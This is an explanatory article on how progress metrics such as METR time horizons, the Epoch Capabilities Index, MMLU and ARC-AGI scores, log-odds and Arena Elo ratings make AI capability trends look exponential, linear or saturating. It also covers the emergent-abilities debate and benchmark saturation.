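# How the choice of progress metric decides whether AI trends look exponential or saturating

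## How can the same progress look exponential on one chart and flat on another?

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by giving successive models similar tests and plotting the results against the models' release dates. The tests range from exam questions to programming jobs that would take a person a working day. The vertical axis may show a percentage of correct answers, a rating, an index, a length of time or a sum of money. The shape of the curve depends on both the models and what the axis measures. Two of the best-known charts in the field cover much the same models over the same years, but their curves have very different shapes.

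One chart comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) into a single number. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) scores 150. On this chart, the best models lie close to a straight, gently rising line.

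The other chart is on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR, a Berkeley non-profit, updates as it tests new models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) give about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. On a linear axis, the horizon curve stays near the bottom of the chart for years and then rises steeply.

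The index suggests steady improvement and the time horizon suggests exponential growth, but the charts are consistent because each fixed gain on the index corresponds to multiplying the horizon by a roughly fixed factor. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to four doublings, a sixteenfold increase in task length.

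### Shapes of growth, and what a logarithmic axis does to them

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, as in 10, 20, 30, 40. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, as in 10, 20, 40, 80, so its doubling time stays constant. In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit within ten years. No real quantity can keep this up for the full ten years, though one might follow the formula for a while.

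Saturating growth follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a gradual approach to a ceiling. Any percentage score must eventually level off because it can't exceed 100%. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart, which tends to happen within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. A measure with no theoretical maximum can still have a practical one. METR warns that its horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its current tasks don't support them. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

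Equal distances represent equal additions on an ordinary axis but equal multiplications on a logarithmic one, so on a logarithmic axis 1 minute is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. On this axis, exponential growth is a straight line whose steepness gives the growth rate. Linear growth gets less and less steep, because going from 10 to 20 doubles the value while going from 30 to 40 adds only a third. Superexponential growth still curves upwards. An S-curve climbs in a nearly straight line and then flattens.

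The time-horizon chart looks much like the index chart when drawn on a logarithmic axis, so most of the visual contrast between them comes from the choice of axis scale.

The choice of axis can't settle every dispute about a trend's shape. The early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential, so data from before the bend are very little help in working out where a ceiling lies, or whether there is one. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-curve to its time horizons, since the data show no slowdown yet and tiny changes in the measurements would move the estimated ceiling enormously.

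### What different scales allow people to say

*Levels of Measurement* recounts that in 1946 the Harvard psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens published a theory in *Science* that sorts measurement scales into four levels. The lowest, the nominal scale, only labels things, like the numbers on football shirts. The other three are directly relevant to AI charts.

An ordinal scale only ranks things. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a table of Stevens's examples, which include the hardness of minerals and raw test scores. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps mean equal amounts. If a room warms from 10 °C to 20 °C and then to 40 °C, the second rise is twice the first. This is also true in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 104. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because zero Celsius is only the point where water freezes. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, has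 a true zero. Warming from 10 °C to 20 °C is a rise from 283 to 293 kelvin, an increase of about 3.5%. The textbook *Introductory Statistics* explains that a person who scores 30 has twice as much of an attribute as a person who scores 15 only if a score of zero means none of it.

Exam marks are hard to place in this scheme because Stevens listed counts as ratio scales and raw scores as ordinal ones, and an exam mark is both a count and a raw score. Eighty correct answers are twice as many as forty, but the pupil with eighty doesn't necessarily know twice as much mathematics, and equal gains in marks aren't necessarily equal gains in knowledge. A pupil who scores 40, 60 and 70 in successive years appears to be slowing down, but if the questions get harder through the exam, the last ten marks may have taken more learning than the twenty before them.

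AI progress is accelerating if the gain in one period is larger than the gain in the equal period before it. On an interval scale, only the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Changing the zero leaves both gains the same, and changing the unit multiplies both by the same factor, so neither change affects which gain is larger. A nonlinear change of scale can affect this comparison. The readings 1, 2, 3 show steady progress, but their squares, 1, 4, 9, show acceleration, and their natural logarithms, 0, 0.69, 1.10, show slowing. All three versions put the models in the same order, so if a test establishes only that order, there is no fact about whether progress is accelerating.

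Saying that one model is "twice as capable" as another, or that capability doubles in a given time, requires a scale whose zero isn't arbitrary, because moving the zero changes the ratio. Epoch AI says the zero of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is arbitrary, and adding 1,000 to every score would lose no information. It therefore makes no sense to ask how long ECI takes to double. Epoch AI does claim that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, which would make ECI an interval scale. It is harder to say whether this claim holds. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test, and IQ is a standard score, which Stevens listed among the interval scales with a question mark.

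Time horizons are measured in minutes, which have a true zero, so GPT-5's 137 minutes is about 34 times as long as GPT-4's 4 minutes. That makes minutes a ratio scale for human working time, but not necessarily for model ability. If they were a ratio scale for ability, the 133-minute gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be about 33 times as large as all the progress that led up to GPT-4. Someone could defend that on the ground that short tasks are worth very little, but it is hard to believe as a description of how much better the models became.

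Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who apply Stevens's categories, including designers of statistical software, ignore the classical criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. The boundaries between the categories are certainly less firm than the names suggest. Stevens called street numbers ordinal, but in a city that numbers its houses by the block, they measure distance fairly well. A number's type depends partly on how someone uses it. That is enough for reading trends, because one can still ask whether a claim about AI progress would remain true after a harmless relabelling of the axis.

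### Five models, one history

A small invented example puts the shapes and the scales together. Suppose a benchmark consists of tasks that each take a skilled person five minutes, all equally hard, and that a model's chance of success on each depends only on its ability. Write *θ* for the ability and *p* for the chance of success. The usual formula linking them is the logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

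Here *e* is about 2.718. The curve is S-shaped. Very low abilities give chances near 0, an ability of zero gives a chance of one half, and very high abilities give chances near 1.

The formula also runs backwards. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p), so a model that succeeds four times in five has odds of 4. Since the chance of failure is e^(−θ) / (1 + e^(−θ)), the division leaves e^θ. Taking the natural logarithm gives

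θ = ln( p / (1 − p) )

which is the log-odds, or logit. Ability in this example is simply the log-odds of success on a five-minute task.

In this example, each doubling of task length lowers a model's log-odds of success by 0.5, so a ten-minute task is as hard for a model of ability 0.5 as a five-minute task is for a model of ability 0. A model of ability θ therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task of 5 × 2^(2θ) minutes. METR's method similarly uses a logistic curve to relate success to human task time.

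Now let one new model appear each year, each 1.5 units more able than the last.

| Year | Ability (log-odds) | Score on the benchmark | Odds of success | Task length at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | 0.05 | 5 seconds |
| 2 | −1.5 | 18.2% | 0.22 | 38 seconds |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 4 | 1.5 | 81.8% | 4.5 | 40 minutes |
| 5 | 3 | 95.3% | 20 | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Ability rises in a straight line, while the score follows an S-curve. The odds of success and the task length both grow exponentially, with the odds multiplying by about 4.5 a year and the task length by 8, or doubling every four months.

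In year five, whether progress is slowing depends on the metric. The annual gain on the benchmark has dropped from 31.8 percentage points to 13.5, while the annual gain in ability has stayed at 1.5 units. The latest model added 280 minutes of task length, eight times the 35 minutes its predecessor added. All of these figures come from the same five models, with no measurement error.

Near the bottom of the S-curve, the score is close to the odds of success, so it grows nearly exponentially, rising almost fourfold from year one to year two. Near the top, the failure rate shrinks nearly exponentially, from 18.2% in year four to 4.7% in year five. The curve looks flat there, but a customer who pays for every mistake would benefit substantially.

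The ability column rises in a straight line partly by convention, so it doesn't settle which column shows the true shape of progress. If we call the odds the model's "strength", S, the formula for the score becomes p = S / (1 + S), which predicts exactly the same percentages for all five models. Strength grows exponentially where ability grew linearly, and no result on the benchmark could favour one description over the other. A good fit to the data therefore doesn't prove that a scale has the right spacing.

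The rule for task length is open to the same doubt. If each doubling of task length above five minutes added only a quarter of a unit of difficulty, task length would grow eightfold a year until year three and 64-fold a year afterwards, even though ability kept improving at the same rate. Real tasks don't follow a constant rule. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated METR's data without assuming one and found that difficulty for AI models hardly changes between tasks of about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

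The choice between scales therefore has to rest on something besides how smoothly a curve runs through the points. Temperature is an encouraging precedent. Mercury and alcohol thermometers marked at the same two fixed points disagree slightly in between, and physicists resolved such disagreements only when thermodynamics supplied a definition of temperature that didn't depend on any particular liquid. AI has no such theory yet, but it has partial anchors outside the tests. METR ties ability to human working time, which makes the result easy to interpret. Epoch AI doesn't tie its index to any outside quantity, which, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, lets it pool many benchmarks but makes the number harder to interpret. Money or the odds of one model beating another could also serve as anchors. Each anchor would make one of the curves in the table the natural one to draw for some purpose, but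 it is unclear whether any would make it the right one for capability in general.

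## Why do benchmark scores flatten out, and why do they sometimes jump?

The useful range of a percentage score is often narrower than 0% to 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, the floor is about 25%, the score a model would get by guessing. One such test is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which covers subjects from genetics to international law and which AI companies long used as a standard test of general knowledge. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives MMLU scores of 32.4% for GPT-2 and 43.9% for GPT-3, the best model when the test came out in 2020.

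Guessing hides part of the difference between those two models. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses the rest. Then

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

which puts *k* at about 10% for GPT-2 and 25% for GPT-3. GPT-3's raw score is about a third higher, but on this reckoning it knows two and a half times as many answers. The correction is rough, because a model that can rule out two of the options will do better than 25% on its guesses.

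Tests without multiple-choice options can have a floor too. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, asks for a complete grid of coloured cells, which is almost impossible to guess. Even so, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced it, advises against giving much weight to scores below 5%, which probably come from crude tricks or chance matches. In May 2025 the best systems scored between 0.9% and 3.0%, so their order on the leaderboard meant little.

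Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can make scores flatten out below 100%. About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, according to Lee, who concludes that a model can't honestly score much above 93%. A model that gets every sound question right and is marked wrong on every flawed one would score 93.5%. A model could score slightly higher, since some flawed questions may have two defensible answers and it will sometimes pick the one in the key. A score well above 93.5% is a reason to suspect that the model saw the key in training.

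### MMLU from launch to plateau

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, nearly double GPT-3's score three years earlier. GPT-4o reached 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. Lee notes that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and that AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

Lee suggests that the differences within that band could be random noise. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so sampling error moves a score near 90% by only about half a point, which is too little to explain the differences alone. Prompt wording and luck on the flawed questions probably matter more. Whatever the cause, the test can no longer rank the best models reliably.

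The plateau shows that leading models can answer nearly all the sound questions of this kind, but models can keep improving after they reach it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, METR's time horizon rose from minutes to hours, while MMLU scores could rise only a few more points.

It is also hard to say how much of the 90% reflects knowledge rather than memorised answers. MMLU's questions are on the internet, where companies get much of their training text. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that when companies keep their training data private, outsiders can't tell whether a model has learned the underlying function or retrieved a memorised answer. Memorisation would make the curve rise and level off earlier than understanding alone would.

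### Counting errors instead of correct answers

Going from 98% to 99% adds one percentage point, just like going from 50% to 51%. But the first gain halves the number of mistakes, while the second removes one mistake in fifty.

If a model's error rate halves every year, from 8% to 4%, 2% and 1%, the points lie on a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic axis. The matching accuracies of 92%, 96%, 98% and 99% appear to level off. But the error-rate axis understates gains at low accuracy. A model that goes from 1% to 10% accuracy solves ten times as many problems, while its error rate falls only from 99% to 90%.

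MMLU looks a bit less stuck when measured by error rate, which was 56.1% for GPT-3, 13.6% for GPT-4 and 9.8% for GPT-4.1. The rate halved about twice between 2020 and 2023 but fell by only 28% in the next two years, so progress still slowed. However, 6.5 of those percentage points come from errors in the test itself, which better models can't remove. Subtracting them leaves 49.6%, 7.1% and 3.3%, so the error rate fell by more than half between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If the true share of flawed questions were 8%, it would have fallen by about two thirds.

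How sharply progress on MMLU seems to have slowed depends heavily on the estimate of how many of its questions are bad. Plotting error rates can keep a benchmark useful for longer, but only while models make many more mistakes than there are in the answer key. Log-odds, which the next section covers, have the same problem when scores are near the maximum.

### Replacing exhausted tests

When models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, researchers write a harder one. Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, co-authored Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025. The best model scored 13.4% on it at launch, and by April 2026 the top score had reached 44.7%. The long record of AI progress is therefore a series of S-curves, each starting near the bottom at about the time the previous one levels off.

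The ARC-AGI puzzles show why benchmarks need to be replaced. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019 to test how well a system learns an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists ten models released between June and November 2026 that all scored 98.5% on it. On ARC-AGI-2, the same models scored between 89.2% and 95.8%. Someone who looked only at the first test would have seen no progress in those five months.

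Percentages on different tests don't share a vertical axis, so they can't be joined into one curve of overall progress. This undermines the argument some people make that the envelope of these S-curves, the line along their tops, shows steady growth even though each curve flattens. For example, models might take two years to get from 10% to 90% on each of three successive tests. Each test covers a range of ability, from the level at which models start to score to the level at which they reach the maximum. The percentages would be the same whether the three ranges were equally wide, which would mean steady progress, or each was twice as wide as the one before, which would mean the pace doubled each time.

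Test designers also decide where each curve begins. They usually make a new benchmark slightly too hard for the best current models, because an easy one would be out of date at launch. A low starting score therefore reflects the design and provides little evidence of how fast the field is moving.

The time people need to solve a task gives a rough outside measure of a benchmark's difficulty. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version of the test, reports that people take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 task. Yet models' scores rose faster on the harder test. The winner of the first formal ARC-AGI-1 competition, hosted by Kaggle in 2020, scored about 20%. In 2024, five years after ARC-AGI-1 came out, the best score in the foundation's own first competition was 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and a year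 later Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

This is fairly good evidence that progress on puzzles of this kind didn't slow down, and weaker evidence that it followed any particular curve. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for years mainly because enlarging models did little to raise them. They rose once "reasoning" models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. The five-year wait partly reflects how long it took to invent that method.

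Practice on similar puzzles may also have helped. When the foundation tested Gemini 3, its reasoning correctly used ARC's number-to-colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. It suggests that developers, intentionally or not, had covered the space of possible puzzles so densely that the model had little left to work out during the test.

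Spending also complicates the trend. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reported in March 2026 that entries to the foundation's competition, which run on limited hardware, had reached only 24% on ARC-AGI-2. It concluded that recent gains reflected computing power as much as better ideas. That gap has since mostly closed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition entry of 2026 scored 91.25%.

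### ARC-AGI-3 and the jump of 2026

ARC-AGI-3 replaced its predecessors' static puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every game, and the best AI model scored 0.5%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November. These scores all come from ARC Prize's standard setup. On another setup, adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

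The scoring rule makes the rise in scores steeper. *ARC-AGI-3* counts the actions a model needs to finish each level, divides a human baseline by that number, and squares the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. Without the squaring, they would get 50% and 20%. The foundation stops a model at roughly five times the human count, so a slower success scores zero.

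Later levels also carry more weight. In a game with five levels, level 1 is worth one fifteenth of the marks and level 5 is worth five fifteenths. Suppose each new model finishes one more level of every game than the last, always as efficiently as the human baseline. The models would score 6.7%, 20%, 40%, 66.7% and 100%, so steady progress of one level per model would look like acceleration. The designers had sensible reasons for these choices, since the early levels are tutorials and the squaring penalizes blind trial and error. But because of them, an upward-bending curve on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence that the underlying ability is accelerating.

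The scores of 100% for humans and under 1% for AI also measure different things. The human figure means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The AI figure measures efficiency relative to the upper-median human player on each level. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games by the same rule. By that estimate, the gap in March was roughly 48% to 0.5%, which is still enormous.

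The rest of the explanation is the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. The harness that ARC Prize used in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. These changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones behind the official scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize responded that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair.

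By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from two setups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, and a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, which also cost less to run. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

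Many reports compare Astra's 99.9%, achieved with the adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. That is still a very large jump for two months, and the better model is the obvious explanation for it. The other 37 points came from the adapter.

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
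| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapted score better reflects what OpenAI's customers get, because its products keep the model's reasoning between steps. The standard score is better for comparing companies, and it still has room to rise, since the best model on it, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scores around 80%. The test is exhausted on the adapted setup, where the cap on scores also hides any further gains. A model that needed a tenth of the human baseline's moves would score 100%, the same as a model that only matched the baseline. The foundation plans to launch a fourth version of the test in early 2027.

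### All the steps or nothing

Many tests give credit only for a complete and correct result. A program passes its checks or fails them, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(success) = p^n

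| Success per step | 10-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | about 0% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |

Between the last two rows, the success rate per step rises by only 4 points, but the success rate on 100-step tasks rises about sixtyfold.

The same models can therefore plateau on one benchmark and jump on another. Suppose the error rate from the earlier example, which halves every year, applies to each step of a task and falls from 8% to 4%, 2%, 1% and finally 0.5%. On a benchmark of single steps, the models would score 92%, 96%, 98%, 99% and 99.5%, and people would call the benchmark saturated. On a benchmark of 100-step tasks, they would score 0.02%, 1.7%, 13%, 37% and 61%. On a test with a few hundred such tasks, the first model would almost certainly score zero, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

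Real tasks rarely fit the formula exactly. Some steps are much harder than others, and a model that misunderstands the task at the start may get every later step wrong, so its errors are not always independent. Most importantly, a model can notice and repair its own mistakes. If a model with 95% success per step repairs four out of five of its errors, only 1% of its steps stay wrong, and its success rate on 100-step tasks rises from 0.6% to 37%. Learning to check its work can therefore sharply raise a model's success rate on long tasks, even if its first attempts at each step get no better.

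### The dispute over emergent abilities

Much of the argument about jumps goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, in which Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Their charts plotted scores against the size of the model or the computing power used to train it. In one case, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when the score rose sharply. If this is right, a company could train a larger model and find capabilities that earlier tests gave no sign of.

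In a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo proposed that a model's error on each piece of text falls smoothly as the model gets larger, and that all-or-nothing scoring turns this smooth fall into a jump, much as p^n does. The jump looks sharper when the models on a chart are far apart in size, because few or no points fall on the steep part of the curve.

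"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how it is measured. The paper rescored the answers of GPT-3 family models on arithmetic problems where their performance had seemed to jump. The new score depended on how many symbols separated an answer from the correct result, so a sum with one wrong digit got most of the credit. Under this rule the models improved gradually. The paper also kept the all-or-nothing rule but generated many more test problems, and found that even the small models did better than chance. They had scored zero before because the tests were too short to catch rare successes.

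Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks and the source of many of the claimed examples. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full marks or none. If the jumps came from the models, they should have appeared under many rules. The researchers also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough score, though nobody had reported such jumps in those networks before.

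The case is strongest for the arithmetic tasks, where the smooth score and the harsh score come from the same answers. The BIG-Bench result depends partly on what counts as a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that a curve counts as emergent if the difference between its highest and lowest scores is more than 100 times the median difference between neighbouring models. The survey calls this rule debatable. If scores typically differ by one point from model to model, a leap from 0% to 90% doesn't qualify. The survey also rejects the conclusion that the jumps disappear, and points to discontinuities that remain in modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and some translation tasks.

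Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), argue that some of the smooth replacement scores improve for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, for example, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. Take two models answering four-option questions whose correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions. One always puts 100% on option A, so it scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. The other always gives each option 25%, which scores 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, but neither model uses the question and both would get a quarter of the answers right. A smooth curve made of such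 gains wouldn't show that the ability itself grew smoothly.

Du and colleagues also trained models of several sizes and plotted their abilities against training loss, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. Performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to a certain point, after which performance rose. They report that continuous metrics "cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". They therefore suggest defining emergence by loss instead of size, calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This claim is more modest than the 2022 one, because loss falls predictably as models grow and only the location of the threshold remains unpredictable, although that may be what people most want to know.

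Another objection does not concern scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a review of the debate, quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from the examples in the prompt. If they are right, a jump may show that a model has become able to use the examples, and the skill being tested may not be new. The same review argues that choosing a metric also involves deciding what it means to master a task. Partial credit makes sense for a translation, but a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, so all-or-nothing scoring suits it better.

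The dispute was still open in October 2026, when *Agentic Large Language Models* described emergent abilities as one of the most interesting phenomena in scaling and then presented the mirage argument as a challenge to how sudden they are. The evidence now supports a position between the two original papers. Harsh scoring and short tests explain many of the famous jumps, probably most of those in BIG-Bench, but a smaller group of tasks still shows a bend when the scores track the ability.

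Where p^n is roughly right, forecasters can predict a jump by measuring *p* on small models, seeing how fast it is improving, and estimating when 100-step tasks will become feasible. This doesn't work for a jump caused by a threshold in the loss, because models that haven't reached the threshold all score at the level of guessing.

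## What changes when scores are converted to log-odds or Elo ratings?

Unlike percentages, log-odds have no upper limit. The conversion used in the five-model example, ln(p / (1 − p)), turns a score of 50% into 0, 73% into about 1, 88% into about 2 and 95% into about 2.9. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

Unlike the error-rate axis, log-odds stretch both ends of the percentage scale equally. Going from 50% to 73% adds 1.0 to the log-odds. Going from 95% to 98% adds almost as much (0.95), and so does going from 2% to 5%.

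The conversion can change the apparent trend on a benchmark. On the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's models gained more than seven times as many percentage points from July to September 2026 as from May to July. In log-odds both gains were 3.0, and the gain from September to November was 0.3. This use of log-odds is shaky because an ARC-AGI-3 score isn't a chance of success. The May score, 0.43%, is also so close to zero that a tiny difference in it would noticeably change the log-odds gain. If it had been 0.86%, the gain from May to July would have been 2.3.

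### Noise near 0% and 100%

A test with 200 questions shows how unstable log-odds become near the maximum.

| Correct answers | Score | Log-odds | Gain from one more correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0 | 0.02 |
| 190 | 95% | 2.94 | 0.11 |
| 198 | 99% | 4.60 | 0.70 |
| 199 | 99.5% | 5.29 | infinite |

On a 200-question test, going from 198 to 199 correct answers raises a model's log-odds about as much as going from 100 to 134, though luck alone can produce the one extra answer. The typical sampling error of the log-odds is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)), where *n* is the number of questions and *p* is the fraction answered correctly. On this test it is 0.14 for a model that gets half the questions right and 0.71 for one that gets 99% right, while the error in the percentage score falls from 3.5 points to 0.7.

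A model with a 99% chance of answering each question correctly will get a perfect score on a 200-question test about 13% of the time, and its log-odds will then be infinite. Statisticians often avoid this by adding half a correct answer and half a wrong one to every model's count, so a perfect score has log-odds of 6.0. Adding one of each gives 5.3. If the best model has a perfect score, its height on the chart depends on which correction the researcher chose.

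Errors in the answer key do the opposite and compress the top of the scale. Suppose four of the 200 answers are wrong. One model gets 95% of the sound questions right and another gets 99%, so their abilities are 1.65 log-odds units apart. If both miss all four flawed questions, they score 93.1% and 97.0%, and the gap shrinks to 0.88.

The flawed questions in MMLU have the same effect. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 0.37 on the published scores. On the sound questions alone, they rose by 0.81 if 6.5% of MMLU's questions are flawed and by 1.18 if 8% are.

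### From contests to ratings

Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, apply the same curve to contests between players. The simplest way to derive them starts with a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each player has a positive strength *S*, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

The odds of A winning are therefore S_A / S_B. If A's strength doubles, its odds double against every opponent. Writing each strength as e^θ gives

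P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

This is the logistic curve again, with the opponent's ability in the place of the task's difficulty. An Elo rating is θ on a different ruler. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives the usual conversion for AI leaderboards:

R = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × θ

The baseline of 1500 is arbitrary because only differences between ratings affect the predictions. One unit of θ is about 174 Elo points. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the scale factor of 400 makes a 400-point gap correspond to odds of 10 to 1. The stronger player's chance of winning is 64% with a 100-point gap, 76% with a 200-point gap, and 99% with an 800-point gap.

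A model that gains 100 Elo points a year improves in a straight line on an Elo chart. Its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 every year. Its win rate against that opponent follows an S-curve and levels off near 100%.

The five invented models gain 1.5 units a year, which is about 261 Elo points. To turn their results into contests, let two models try the same task and declare a winner only if one succeeds and the other fails. The odds that the winner is A are

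p_A(1 − p_B) / ( p_B(1 − p_A) ) = e^(θ_A − θ_B)

which is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. The later models' odds against the year-one model would be 4.5 to 1, 20 to 1, 90 to 1 and 403 to 1.

### How a chatbot arena produces ratings

The best-known AI ratings of this kind come from Arena, whose website used to be called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count towards the rankings only if the voter cast them before seeing the names.

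Arena first used the updating rule from chess. After each battle, a model's rating changes by *K* times the difference between its result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the result predicted from the two models' ratings. With K = 4, a model that beats an equal opponent gains 2 points, and one that beats an opponent rated 400 points lower gains about 0.4. Arena later switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once, which finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A model that had won every battle would get an infinite rating, just as a model with 200 correct answers out of 200 would get infinite log-odds. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* adds a small penalty on extreme ratings to the fit, which keeps them finite.

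Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company discards about 10% of votes because their prompts nearly repeat very common ones, removes conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its name, and gives less weight to battles between models that appear often.

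### The top ratings are rising slowly

On 22 November, Arena (2026) listed 427 models for everyday text chat, with ratings based on more than 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527, and the top 15 models were within 34 points of one another. With a 34-point gap, the leader would win about 55% of its battles against the fifteenth model.

Claude Opus 4.6 (High), which joined the leaderboard in February, was still seventh with a rating of 1,503, and the six models above it all came later. About nine months of new releases had therefore raised the top rating by 24 points, so the top model would be expected to win 53% of battles against the best model of February.

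The top rating rose faster before February 2026 than it has since. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 now ranks 307th, below a small IBM model rated 1,305, so Gemini 4 Carbon is at least 222 points ahead of it. Measured on today's ratings, the top rating rose by at least 198 points in the 35 months before February 2026, or more than 5 points a month, and has risen by about 2.5 points a month since.

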